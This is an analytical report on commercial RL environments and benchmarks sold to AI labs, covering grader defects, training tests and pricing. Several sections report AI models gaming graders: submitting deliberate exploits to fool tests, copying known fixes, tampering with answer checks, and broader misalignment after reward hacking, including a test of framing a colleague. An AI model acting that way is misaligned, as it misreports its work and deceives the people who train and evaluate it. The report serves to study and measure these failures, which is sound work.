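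Opinions differ on whether models are becoming more or less likely to exploit such openings. Barber and Denain wrote in January 2026 that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year. Jain reports the opposite trend for several models in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, the source of Cursor's finding that Opus 4.8 had often retrieved known fixes. When Cursor cut off access to the fixes, SWE-Bench Pro scores fell by less than a point for the older Opus 4.6, 14.1 points for Opus 4.8 and 20.7 points for Cursor's own Composer 2.5. Scores for OpenAI's models generally fell less. Models also tried to hack more often when Cursor prompted them to keep working without stopping.

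SWE-Marathon, whose tasks take an agent up to ten hours, gives a different ranking. Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each task, for 1,300 attempts, and had a judging model read the full record of each. The agent took at least one step towards an exploit in 13.8% of attempts, and in 10.2% (132 attempts) it submitted work containing a deliberate way around the grader. GPT-5.5 did so in 26% of its 200 attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22% of its own, but Opus 4.7 in only 0.5%.

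OpenAI's models appear to reward-hack relatively little in Cursor's tests, but GPT-5.5 appears to do it the most in SWE-Marathon. This may be partly because the two studies count different acts. Copying a public fix when the internet is open is closer to ordinary programming than submitting something designed to fool the tests. The harness also makes a difference. In a sample of failures that Desai and colleagues classified, reward hacking accounted for 24% of GPT-5.5's failures in OpenAI's own coding tool and 57% in a plain open-source harness. Vendors therefore can't assume that a customer's model will behave honestly in their environments just because it did elsewhere.

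None of the 132 exploits earned a reward, because SWE-Marathon's defences caught them all. No combination of model and harness solved more than 30% of the tasks, so if the graders had accepted GPT-5.5's exploits, they would have made up at least 46% of its rewarded attempts, close to the split in the worked example. Desai and colleagues treat the exploit rate as a lower bound, since their audit finds an exploit only if it leaves traces in the record or sets off an alarm in the grader. An undetected exploit would have counted as a genuine success.

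### A benchmark on which every model scored zero

A faulty grader is hardest to tell from a weak model when every attempt fails. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built mainly at Meta, a model gets a program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation, and must write a replacement from scratch. The 200 programs range from small utilities to FFmpeg, a large video tool. An AI agent with access to the source code wrote the tests, 770 for the median task, and the team discarded any that the original program failed or that a dummy program passed. A task counts as solved only when the replacement passes every test, and none of the nine models solved any. The best, Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks.

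If a model must pass every test to solve a task, one unfair test out of 770 makes the task unsolvable, though failing it would lower the share of tests passed by only 0.13 percentage points. Yang and colleagues therefore audited all 200 tasks. They found no test that used an option missing from the program's documentation, and they argue that a model can discover any behaviour the tests check by running the original program. But the model still has to think of the right input, and the agent that wrote the tests could find unusual ones by reading the source code. Snorkel AI reports that GPT-5.5 solved one of the 200 tasks a week after the launch, so at least that task is possible.

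The share of tests passed is a more forgiving score, but Yang and colleagues warn that it doesn't reliably track how much of the program works. If 300 of the 770 tests exercise the same easy command, a model gets 300 points for a single skill. Vetto, a company that builds such tasks, tries to fix this in *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 tasks in the same format. It uses up to 15 independent runs by five leading models to write tests for each program, then removes tests that repeat or include one another. With the overlap removed, extra runs let the tests cover more behaviour without multiplying the credit for any part of it.

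Vetto adds several rounds of inspection. Agents called judges investigate a task and report faults, then agents called doctors make limited repairs and send the task back for the same checks. Other agents try to cheat. When a task keeps failing, a person repairs it, rejects it or tells the doctor what to do, and people make the final decision on every task. Vetto has a commercial interest in finding faults in the original benchmark, but duplicate tests are a real problem for anyone who uses the share of tests passed as a reward.

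### Checking a grader before the sale

The simplest checks don't require running a model. SWE-Marathon's reviewers accept a task only if the author's own solution passes and an agent that does nothing fails. This catches graders that are broken outright, but not tests that require the author's choice of function name, because the author's solution already uses it.

The next step is to let strong models attempt the task. Desai and colleagues typically run three attempts. A shortcut that a model takes 5% of the time has only a 14% chance of appearing in three attempts, compared with 96% in 64. But 64 attempts at a ten-hour task would be very expensive, so they also have an agent look for ways to pass without doing the work, and revise any task where it finds one.

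Reviewers then read the records of successful attempts to catch false passes, and the records of failed attempts to rule out apparent gaps in the model's ability that have other causes. When Desai and colleagues sorted 746 failed attempts, they found that 141 had crashed before the agent did anything and another 79 had left too little evidence to assign a cause. Nearly 30% of the failures therefore couldn't count as evidence of a weakness in the model.

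Judging models can do much of this reading, but not reliably enough to be the only protection. Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access, forbade them to cheat, and had nine AI judges decide whether each attempt broke the rule. A majority of the judges flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Opus 4.6 and 20% for Gemini 3 Flash, but the judges disagreed on 40–57% of tasks for these three models. Yang and colleagues concluded that the benchmark should block the internet altogether, which avoids having to decide what counts as cheating.

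Hidden tests can detect hacking without a judge. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) shows a coding agent tests that check each feature separately and holds back others that combine the same features as a user would. An agent that does well on the visible tests and badly on the hidden ones has worked towards the tests rather than the specification, and the gap between its two scores measures the extent of the hacking. A weak model could also show a gap without hacking, because combining features is harder, so a vendor would still want to read some of the attempts.

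Having another expert solve the task blind tests fairness more directly than any of these methods. This is realistic for a two-hour spreadsheet task, but Desai and colleagues estimate that their tasks would take an expert between 40 and 400 hours, so solving each one a second time would add years of work to a benchmark of 20. A successful solution also tests only one route, and the rubric may still reject other valid ones.

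Mercor checks a rubric by comparing its ranking of attempts with a human ranking. Foody says the aim is for the rubric to put 100 attempts in the order that people would. In practice, Mercor scores ten attempts by the model the customer wants to improve, and AI agents and human reviewers check whether the scores fit the goal of the task. If the rubric and a lawyer agree on which attempt is better in 36 of the 45 possible pairs, the vendor can use the other nine to find which criteria to rewrite.

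For RL, the right check is whether the judge ranks memos correctly, since marking every memo ten points too low leaves every GRPO advantage unchanged. A judge that gives longer memos five extra points changes the ranking and teaches the model to write long memos. An evaluation also needs accurate scores, since a uniformly harsh judge would make the model look worse than it is.

Revising a grader to stop it accepting bad work can easily make it reject good work, and vice versa. A vendor that finds an exploit will tend to add stricter tests, and strict tests rejected correct solutions in more than a third of the problems OpenAI examined. After each change, the vendor has to run the known good and known bad attempts through the grader again. This still misses some errors. Three experts had reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified, but the remaining faults came to light only when a model was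 strong enough to fail mainly on the faulty problems. OpenAI adds that models now make such faults much easier to find, because they can inspect prompts, tests and attempts in far more detail than was practical before.

### What a model learns from being rewarded for cheating

A lab that trains on a faulty grader wastes computing power and may also end up with a model that behaves badly in other settings. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that learned reward hacking in the coding environments it uses to train its commercial models, and then showed misaligned behaviour in unrelated tests. The researchers had helped the models find the hacks, either by describing them in the prompt or by first training the models on invented articles and papers about them. The study therefore shows what can happen after a model learns to hack, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary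 training leads to hacking.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models and environments, because outsiders couldn't examine Anthropic's. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, trained four models on programming problems whose grading had three deliberate weaknesses. When the prompt described the weaknesses and told the models not to use them, all four learned to use them in most runs. When the models knew of the weaknesses only from invented documents, the two Olmo models learned to hack and the two GPT-OSS models did not.

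Golechha and colleagues conclude that reward hacking was consistent in their runs but wider misalignment was not. In the runs using invented documents, the Olmo models' overall misalignment score ended between 5.7% and 12.8%. Most of the increase came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague, on which one run reached 65%. The largest GPT-OSS model hardly changed when the prompt described the hacks, and it became significantly less misaligned when that prompt was combined with the documents. For two of the models, reading the documents raised the score before any RL, which Anthropic had not seen.

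*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a more consistent effect from a simpler open environment, with four or five training runs per setting. Models that learned to hack became more misaligned, whether they knew of the hacks from a prompt or from documents. Inoculation prompting, or telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable in this setting, reduced the misalignment without any repair to the grader. Training the model beforehand on documents meant to have the same effect did not reduce it, although the model seemed to believe them. Training in environments that resisted hacking also reduced misalignment.

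Together, the studies make some spread likely, but its size is very uncertain, and the open models are much smaller than those that labs sell. A lab could use inoculation prompting as a precaution, but the model would have practised cheating instead of the job, so the lab would still need a sound grader.

The danger is even greater when a lab collects successful attempts for another model to imitate. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) built a small environment in which a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the check on its answer. The environment records both the test result and whether the answer is actually correct, so they could measure hacking exactly. Models learned to hack when as little as 1% of the examples they imitated contained hacks. The hacking reappeared during later RL, which strengthened it and spread it to other kinds of task.

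If a model truly solves a task in 5% of attempts, keeping false passes below 1% of the collected successes requires a grader that wrongly passes fewer than one in about 1,900 failed attempts. Few graders are likely to be that accurate. Many false passes are honest mistakes that the grader missed, and a model trained to imitate them would learn sloppiness more than cheating. A lab that buys recorded successes on hard tasks therefore has good reason to have someone check the recorded attempts before training on them.

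## Showing that training on an environment improves a model

A fair grader and a suitable pass rate make a task usable, but they don't show whether training on it will improve a lab's model. The model could perhaps learn the same skill from data the lab already owns, or it might learn something that works only inside the vendor's software. To find out, someone has to train a model on the tasks and measure its performance before and after. Vendors can't do this with the labs' private models, so they use open ones, whose weights anyone can download and change.

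### What a training test measures

A small trial can show whether a model can learn the tasks. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), a guide written with the developers of the training software SkyRL, recommends training a model repeatedly on a handful of tasks. If the model can't learn those, a full run will also fail. Mercor used 32 tasks, all with scores that varied between attempts. The model had much more trouble with tasks whose grader compared files before and after the attempt. The program that extracted the changes was at fault, and after Mercor replaced it, the model could learn those tasks too.

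The full test is to train a model on the whole collection and measure it on unseen tasks of the same kind, which can be more or less unfamiliar. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GLM 4.6 on 1,000 tasks from Surge AI's simulation of a computer-parts retailer and tested it on another 150. They split the tasks at random, so the test involved the same company and 23 tools as the training. Mercor reserves whole worlds for testing, so its models are tested on companies and files they have never seen, though the tools and rubric style stay the same.

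A model that has learned to exploit a quirk of an environment can keep scoring well on unseen tasks from that environment, because those tasks share the quirk. Surge AI therefore uses unseen tasks to check that the training worked, and judges the environment's value on outside benchmarks.

The third measurement covers skills that the training might have damaged. Mercor uses HLE and GPQA, two sets of very hard exam questions, and found no significant loss on either after its runs. But exam questions cover little of what a lab's customers do with a model. In *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the coding company Cognition reports that more RL raised its model's score on SWE-Bench Pro by 11%. The model also began to overthink and check its own work excessively, which users would notice even though a pass rate doesn't measure it.

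### Separating the dataset from everything else

A comparison of scores before and after training credits the dataset with everything that changed in between. The most important control is a second model that receives the same amount of training on other tasks:

effect of the dataset = score after training on it − score after equal training on a comparison dataset

The models being compared have to get the same amount of training, because more practice usually makes a model look better. In the TRACE experiment, the single adapter trained on all four diagnosed weaknesses gained 8 points, only 2.5 more than Kang and colleagues got from RL in general-purpose environments.

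The harness has to stay the same too. Before training its smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Mercor read the records of the model's attempts and repaired the harness. Some Python packages were missing, the PowerPoint tool returned nothing even when it had worked, and the PDF reader garbled tables with several columns. The repairs raised the untrained model's average score from 22.74% to 28.69%, about as much as one pass through the training tasks would have added on the unrepaired harness. A vendor that made these repairs between the two measurements could have credited the whole gain to its data.

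Chance affects both testing and training. Mercor found that a single test over 480 tasks could vary by 1–3 points, so it averaged three tests and treated differences of about a point as ties. But testing the same model three times doesn't show how a second training run would have turned out. Suppose that otherwise identical training runs differ with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With one run on each of two datasets, the difference between the results has a standard error of 2.1 points, which could hide a real gain of two points. Five runs on each dataset would reduce the standard error to 0.95 points. Mercor's best-known experiment cost $500,000 in computing, and at that price the ten runs would cost $5 million, so it is not surprising that few vendors repeat their training.

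### Mercor's runs on APEX-Agents

APEX-Agents has 480 test tasks, divided equally among corporate law, investment banking and management consulting. A model passes a task only if its work meets every criterion in the rubric. Mercor sells similar tasks from the same network of experts and has reported three rounds of training on them.

*Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) describes a training run that used 874 tasks in 50 worlds. Applied Compute, a company that trains models for businesses, gave GLM 4.6 one pass through the tasks. The model's pass rate on the test tasks was 3.8% before training and nearly doubled afterwards.

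Foody presents the second round to prospective customers. Applied Compute trained the newer GLM 4.7 on 1,800 tasks, by Foody's count, using about $500,000 of computing. The pass rate in corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%, or from about 8 of the 160 law tasks to about 43, a difference far too large to be chance. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the improvement over the first round to the larger dataset, but the starting model had also changed.

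According to a footnote in their post, the untrained model also used a different harness, called ReAct, while the trained one used a simpler loop. Foody and colleagues say that ReAct often improves performance, in which case the reported gain understates the real one. But Mercor's later repairs show that a harness can move scores by several points, and nobody has published a result for the untrained GLM 4.7 in the simpler loop. The 22-point rise is strong evidence that the model improved, but the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

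For the third round, in September 2026, Mercor trained two Qwen models on 1,928 tasks. The larger model, with 397 billion parameters, improved its score from 16.11% to 27.29%, and Mercor reports gains of 10 to 12 points for both models. This is the best documented of the three rounds. Mercor released the training program, the trained models and the records of the test attempts, so outsiders can check the scores. But they can't repeat the training without buying the tasks, and Mercor reports no run on a comparison dataset.

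In the guide's comparison of training methods, attempts at tasks ranged from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The usual way of averaging over tokens let the tasks with the longest attempts dominate training, and giving every task equal weight added 3.9 points. The result a vendor gets from the same tasks can therefore depend noticeably on how well it trains the model.

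### More tasks or better ones

The clearest public comparison between datasets comes from *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), which built 5,545 coding tasks automatically from 3,185 open-source projects. For each task, an agent removes a working feature from a project, describes what the feature should do and writes hidden tests based on how the original code behaves. The model being trained has to put the feature back. The team, mostly from the Chinese company Xiaomi, trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 on the full set, on random subsets of 1,000 and 3,000 tasks, and on about 8,000 tasks that had not been cleaned or filtered, with otherwise identical settings.

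| Training tasks | Unseen CodeMidas tasks | DeepSWE, an outside coding benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 10.0% |
| 1,000 filtered | 41.3% | 17.6% |
| 3,000 filtered | 43.2% | 19.1% |
| 5,545 filtered | 44.7% | 21.7% |
| About 8,000 unfiltered | 40.2% | 17.1% |

The first 1,000 filtered tasks produced about two-thirds of the full gain on both tests, and did slightly better than 8,000 unfiltered ones. The filters removed tasks with leaked solutions, tests that disagreed with a reviewer's judgement, and tasks that a strong model always passed or always failed. The experiment tested these filters together with the cleaning, so it can't show which step mattered most.

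Ye and colleagues conclude that a larger number of good tasks gives better results, but the evidence for this is weaker. If the stated batch size of 32 counts tasks, as is usual, 70 training steps used about 2,240 of them. The runs with 3,000 and 5,545 tasks would both have stopped before finishing their sets, and would have differed only in which tasks were randomly drawn. The team appears to have trained once on each set, so the gap between the two results could be luck. The comparison with unfiltered tasks doesn't have this problem. Both models would have practised on a similar number of tasks, and the one with cleaner tasks learned more.

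### How far the gains carry

Vendors usually report that a model also improves on benchmarks it was not trained for. The table gives changes in percentage points. Toolathlon contains 108 long tasks across 32 applications, GDPval tests professional work in 44 occupations, and BFCL tests whether a model calls software functions correctly. The last row comes from *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Fudan University, the Chinese company Meituan and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

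| Model and training | Unseen tasks of the same kind | Other benchmarks or environments |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 on Mercor's tasks | +21.9 (law only) | Toolathlon +8.0, GDPval +7.7, APEX +5.7 |
| GLM 4.6 on Surge AI's retailer | +11.4 | τ²-Bench retail +7.4, Toolathlon +6.8, BFCL parallel calls +4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B on Surge AI's office tasks | +17.3 | Toolathlon +9.6, τ²-Bench +5.3, BFCL +3.5 |
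| MiMo-V2.5 on CodeMidas | +9.7 | ProgramBench +17.0, DeepSWE +11.7, Terminal-Bench +8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B on one of five environments | +41.5 on average | +3.4 on average |

Points aren't comparable across benchmarks. GLM 4.6 already scored 91% on BFCL's parallel calls, for example, so it had little room to improve there. The ProgramBench figure counts programs that pass at least 95% of their tests, not finished ones. Even so, the gains from office and customer-service training clearly shrink outside the original environment. Surge AI's second environment collection has the same name as the Toolathlon benchmark, so that benchmark is probably more similar to the training tasks than the other two are.

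*Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set* (Robinson, 2026) reports how Mercor's trained GLM 4.7 performed on benchmarks it was not trained on. On APEX, an older Mercor benchmark that provides all the necessary files and requires no tools, the model improved most in medicine and law, although its training had covered only law, consulting and finance. In a medical task that Robinson examined, the original and trained models both picked the right categories of test, but the original left out details such as which veins to scan. This suggests that the training taught thoroughness, which is useful in many jobs. The finance score fell slightly, within the margin of error, and the GDPval result comes from a single run.

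Xi and colleagues found much weaker transfer. They trained small Qwen models in one of five environments, such as a web shop or a simulated household, and tested them in the other four. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training lowered the score in five of these 20 combinations. The largest drop came after training in BabyAI, a grid world that lists the available actions at every step. The model came to rely on the list, and its score in the web shop, which has no such list, fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Training on search questions instead raised the web-shop score from 28.59 to 47.07, because the model had learned to write better queries and pick facts out of long results.

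These environments are simpler than the ones vendors sell, and a lab would rarely train a model in only one. Xi and colleagues found that training on all five, either mixed or in sequence, mostly preserved earlier skills. Their average transfer of 3.4 points is therefore a better guide to the value of a single narrow environment than to that of a broad collection such as Surge AI's or Mercor's. Vendors also choose which runs to publish, so the true average for commercial datasets is probably lower than the table suggests.

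Bad results can come from the reward as well as from the tasks. *TIER* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B on the same 1,240 examples with several scoring rules and then testing it on BFCL. The untrained model scored 64.31%. One rule raised this to 68.92%, while another, ToolRL, lowered it to 37.27%, so a lab that had tried only ToolRL might have blamed the vendor's tasks. Under ToolRL, the score on questions where the model should call no function fell from 79.08% to 0.81%. The model had apparently learned that calling a function is always rewarded. Training the model to imitate the same examples also lowered the overall score, to 61.47%.

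Nobody has established what makes an environment transfer well. Mehta and colleagues credit diverse tasks, expert-written rubrics and realistic workflows, but they leave to future work the obvious test of training on a deliberately degraded version of the environment. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) instead points to how much information the environment gives about its state and how much planning it requires. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than others. Labs have more reason to trust coding tasks, and the CodeMidas results support that view.

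### Skill or familiarity with the format

Much of what these models learned was simply how to work in an environment. Before training, GLM 4.7 ran code in 19% of its APEX-Agents attempts, often failed to open the right documents, and sometimes repeated the same broken tool call. It often answered only that it couldn't find the files. After training, it ran code in 98% of attempts and averaged 43 steps instead of 72. Some of the gain on legal tasks therefore came from attempts where the original model had barely started the legal work.

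Surge AI saw something similar in office tasks. In one, the model had to read four library reports and write a list of books to add or delete. The original model gathered the right evidence but never wrote the file. On Toolathlon's office category, the original model scored 0% and the trained model scored 16.5%. Finishing a job is a skill users would value, but a lab whose model already finishes its work would gain little from this part of the training.

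Switching the harness is a good way to test how much a model has just adapted to one set of tools. Mercor tested its two Qwen models in another harness, OpenCode, where they had to work through code instead of the document and email tools they had trained with. The models kept most of their improvement, and both also improved on Terminal-Bench, which uses different tasks and a third harness. This is good evidence that they learned more than how to use Mercor's tools. The smaller model kept more of its gain, probably because it had already shifted towards using code during training.

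The style of the rubrics is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gains. GLM 4.7's final answers became about three times as long after training, partly because the model gave up less often. A longer answer is more likely to mention something on a checklist, and both APEX benchmarks use rubrics from Mercor's experts. GDPval is a better check because professionals compare pieces of work, and the gain there suggests that the extra material was useful.

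The scoring method also affects what a buyer can conclude. Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) reports that training raised GLM-5.1 from 85.3% to 91.3% of rubric criteria on Harvey's legal benchmark, ahead of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. But according to Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute*, the trained model met every criterion on only 12.6% of tasks. It had improved at nearly every part of the job, but a lawyer would still need to correct most of the documents.

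### From an open model to a stronger private one

A leading lab wants to know what a dataset would do for its own model. Results on open models may not predict this, because some of their gains come from learning what leading models already do. After training, GLM 4.7 used about four times as many tokens per attempt, which brought it much closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Those models already read widely before answering, so they wouldn't gain twenty points from learning to.

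On the other hand, some trained models overtook the leading models of the time on the vendor's own kind of task. After training, GLM 4.6 passed 36.76% of the unseen tasks in Surge AI's retailer environment, compared with 33.49% for Claude Opus 4.5, and Mercor's trained GLM 4.7 ranked first in corporate law. The stronger models evidently had not fully learned everything the tasks could teach, even if part of that was the rubric writers' preferences.

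In Mercor's September runs, two open Qwen models improved most in different fields after training on the same tasks. The 35-billion-parameter model gained most in corporate law, and the 397-billion-parameter model gained most in management consulting. A lab therefore can't assume that GLM's 22-point gain in law will carry over to its own model. Pass rates also differ between models, so tasks that gave GLM a useful mix of successes and failures may be too easy for a leading model.

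A vendor could improve its forecast by training several open models of increasing strength and checking whether the gain shrinks. Mehta and colleagues leave other base models to future work, and Foody says that Mercor is redoing many of its runs on the newer Kimi K3. For now, a good result on an open model mainly shows that the tasks are learnable and the graders work. That gives a lab a reason to run its own test, but it is weak evidence of how large the lab's gain will be.

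### How labs test what they buy

A lab can measure a dataset's value by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether the training mix includes the dataset, then comparing them on its internal evaluations. Researchers call this an ablation. Both copies get the same total amount of training, and the lab usually uses a smaller model or a shorter run to save money. The lab can add a sample of the dataset before the purchase to decide whether to buy it, and remove the dataset later to decide whether to keep it.

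The two tests can give different results because datasets overlap. Suppose a model scores 40% without any spreadsheet tasks, 46% with either of two vendors' sets, and 47% with both. Each vendor can truthfully report a six-point gain from its own training test. A lab that owns both sets and removes either one from training will see the score fall by only one point, and might wrongly conclude that neither set helps much.

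Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on Chinese data companies, describes how some labs have begun to calculate the return on purchased data, run ablations and blacklist vendors whose data turns out to be a mess. One team divides its model's abilities into more than twenty basic skills and 80 to 90 professional uses. Its researchers add data for one branch of abilities at a time, adjust the proportions and check which abilities have improved. Labs can also train specialist models separately before combining them, which makes it easier to test, for example, a legal dataset on a legal model first. The report relies largely on unnamed insiders, and the American labs have published little about how they test the data they buy.

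Vendors seldom learn how much their environments improved a lab's model. Telling a vendor would reveal a weakness of the model and what the lab was training for, and would help the vendor ask for a higher price. By the time the lab releases the model, even the lab may not know what one vendor's tasks contributed. Huxiu reports that a lab may turn 100,000 purchased items into 300,000 by changing their form, and the model learns from them alongside data from many other sources.

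For most vendors, the best available evidence that their data worked is a repeat order, but the lab may have reordered before testing the data. Training an open model on the data gives a vendor information that its customers withhold. Mercor uses these training runs to decide where its experts' time is most useful, as well as to advertise its data.

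## Prices, contracts and dependence on a few buyers

A new vendor has no repeat orders, so it first has to persuade someone at a lab to try its work. Andon Labs let Anthropic use its tests for free, but one founder said on Latent Space that payment took a while to follow and that he wasn't sure this was the best way to start. His co-founder suggests publishing an evaluation that tests something new, ranks stronger models above weaker ones and doesn't saturate easily, then approaching labs once it has attracted some attention. This can also be slow, as almost nobody noticed Vending-Bench when it came out in February 2025, until someone else's post about it went viral around Easter.

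Free trials are riskier for vendors of training tasks than for vendors of evaluations. A lab needs an evaluation again for every new model, but once it has trained on a task, it already has much of what it would have paid for. Vendors of training tasks are therefore better off offering a small sample or a paid pilot.

According to The Information's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, individual teams or researchers often sign their own contracts with vendors, and Anthropic has tried many start-ups. At OpenAI, a central data team manages the suppliers. The smaller contracts range from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, so a start-up can grow fairly quickly from nothing to $10 million in annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year).

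After a pilot, a lab can order tasks one by one, buy a whole environment, or buy a ready-made set. Forbes described standardised datasets that vendors can offer to several buyers, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). A ready-made set saves time, but the lab's competitors can buy it too.

### What tasks and applications cost

Most of the public prices come from Barber and Denain's interviews, so they are almost a year old. The last two rows of the table come from Huxiu, which attributes them to several people familiar with the Chinese industry.

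| What the lab buys | Price | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Most tasks | $200–$2,000 each | January 2026 |
| An unusually complex software task | $20,000, rarely | January 2026 |
| A simple copy of a website | about $20,000 | January 2026 |
| A high-quality copy of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 | January 2026 |
| A record of a user's actions, in China | 1,000–3,000 yuan (about $150–$440) | November 2026 |
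| A complete record of a piece of work, in China | about 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) | November 2026 |

The price range for tasks is the best supported of these figures because several interviewees agreed on it, while only one gave the $300,000 figure. The Chinese prices are for recordings of people working, which may come without a grader, but the prices are still high enough to tempt companies in other businesses. The founder of a profitable AI application told Huxiu that when he asked a friend at DeepSeek for technical advice, the friend suggested he give up the product and sell data.

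The more tasks share a software clone, the less it adds to the cost of each. If a lab buys 300 tasks that run in a $300,000 clone of Slack, the clone adds $1,000 per task. If it buys only 30, the clone adds $10,000 per task, far more than the tasks themselves usually cost. A $20,000 clone shared by 300 tasks adds only $67 per task, but one lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many website clones are too buggy to be useful.

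One researcher had seen contracts of $300,000–$500,000 with a single customer, and a founder said contracts often reach seven figures per quarter. At the usual prices, $300,000 buys between 150 and 1,500 tasks. Vendors have trouble producing more tasks without lowering quality. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. A researcher worried about how to make sure contractors weren't using a language model to do the work.

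### Whether a cheap task saves money

The purchase price is only part of what a task costs a lab, which also has to pay for the computing used to train on it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that this makes cheap tasks a false economy. They wrote the piece for Mechanize in August 2025 and estimated the computing cost as follows:

- An attempt uses 500,000 tokens. At $15 per million, the price xAI then charged for output from its Grok 4 model, that costs $7.50.
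- With 64 attempts in a group, using the task once costs $480.
- A lab uses the task five times across its research and production runs, for a total of $2,400.

Suppose that one vendor charges $500 per task and 30% of its tasks are defective, while another charges $1,000 and only 5% are. If the lab trains on everything it buys, it pays for the computing on the defective tasks as well:

cost per usable task = (price + computing) ÷ (1 − defective share)

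| Computing per task | $500 task, 30% defective | $1,000 task, 5% defective |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $714 | $1,053 |
| $600 | $1,571 | $1,684 |
| $900 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| $2,400 | $4,143 | $3,579 |

Using Mechanize's estimate, the task with twice the price costs 14% less overall. The defect rates are invented, but 30% is close to what audits found in the public benchmarks Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro.

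The result depends on the computing cost being above $900, and the $2,400 was a forecast. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues estimated that the average attempt used around 100,000 tokens, which gives a total of $480. They multiplied this by five to get $2,400 because Epoch AI had found that attempts were growing fivefold each year. Barber and Denain later quoted the $2,400 as an estimate of what labs already spend.

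With 16 attempts per group instead of 64, the total falls to $600 and the cheaper task is the better buy. Mercor's $500,000 training run on 1,800 tasks used about $280 of computing per task. A lab would have to repeat a run like that four times before the more expensive task became the better buy, although training a leading lab's own model would presumably cost more.

Using Grok 4's public price assumes the lab could have sold the same computing to customers. That assumption is reasonable for a lab whose chips are always busy, but the price overstates the cost for a lab with spare capacity.

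The calculation also assumes that the lab doesn't find the defects until it has paid for the computing. If it could identify every defective task beforehand for less than about $325 per task, the cheaper vendor would be the better buy even with $2,400 of computing. Spending $325 on a task would pay for about 43 attempts, which might reveal a broken environment but could easily miss an unfair test.

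On the other hand, a defective task may teach the model something wrong, and the formula only accounts for the task being wasted. This possibility strengthens the case for paying more. So does Ye and colleagues' finding that 1,000 filtered coding tasks improved a model slightly more than about 8,000 unfiltered ones. But a high price doesn't guarantee few defects, and Mechanize has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells carefully made tasks. Its argument is best read as a reason for labs to measure defect rates before they compare prices.

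Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year, labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. Five months later, Barber and Denain's interviewees still mostly reported prices of $200–$2,000 per task. The year ended in August 2026, and there is no public price survey from after that date to check the prediction against.

### The value of a single evaluation task

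Under the same assumptions, computing costs are much higher for an evaluation task, because a lab runs it on one checkpoint after another. Thirty attempts at $7.50 each cost $225 per checkpoint, or $22,500 over 100 checkpoints. This is more than nine times the $2,400 for a training task.

A defect also does more damage in an evaluation than in training data. One broken task in an evaluation set of 200 can move the score by half a percentage point, which could mislead researchers comparing training methods. One broken task among 5,000 training tasks will rarely matter that much. A lab can therefore justify paying several times more for an evaluation task if it is less likely to be defective. But labs need far fewer evaluation tasks, so a vendor can still earn most of its money from training data.

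### Paying to keep a task from competitors

Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. If 1,000 tasks cost $500,000 without exclusivity, a lab would pay about $2 million to $2.5 million to be the only buyer.

Without an exclusive deal, the vendor would need to sell the task set to four or five labs to earn the same amount. Very few labs can afford to buy on this scale, so the exclusive price is roughly what the vendor would get from selling to nearly all the leading American ones. The vendor also gets the money at once, which helps because tasks lose value as models improve.

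Exclusivity costs a lab an extra $1.5 million or more but buys only a head start, because another vendor may already be working on the same weakness. The vendor that sold the tasks also keeps what it learned about finding the weakness and writing graders for it, and the newsletter ChinaTalk found that vendors may adapt or reuse environments, according to EconoTimes. An exclusive contract is worth most when the tasks depend on something hard to replace, such as a company's private files or a small group of specialists. For ordinary spreadsheet tasks, a lab could buy four or five times as many without exclusivity for the same money.

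### What the vendors earn

Mercor's finances are the best documented. It had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that, or $559 million, came from companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as newer labs such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. The $614 million covers all of Mercor's data and evaluation work, so it is a poor guide to revenue from environments.

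Most of the money goes to the experts, about two-thirds according to a Chinese summary of the same documents, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

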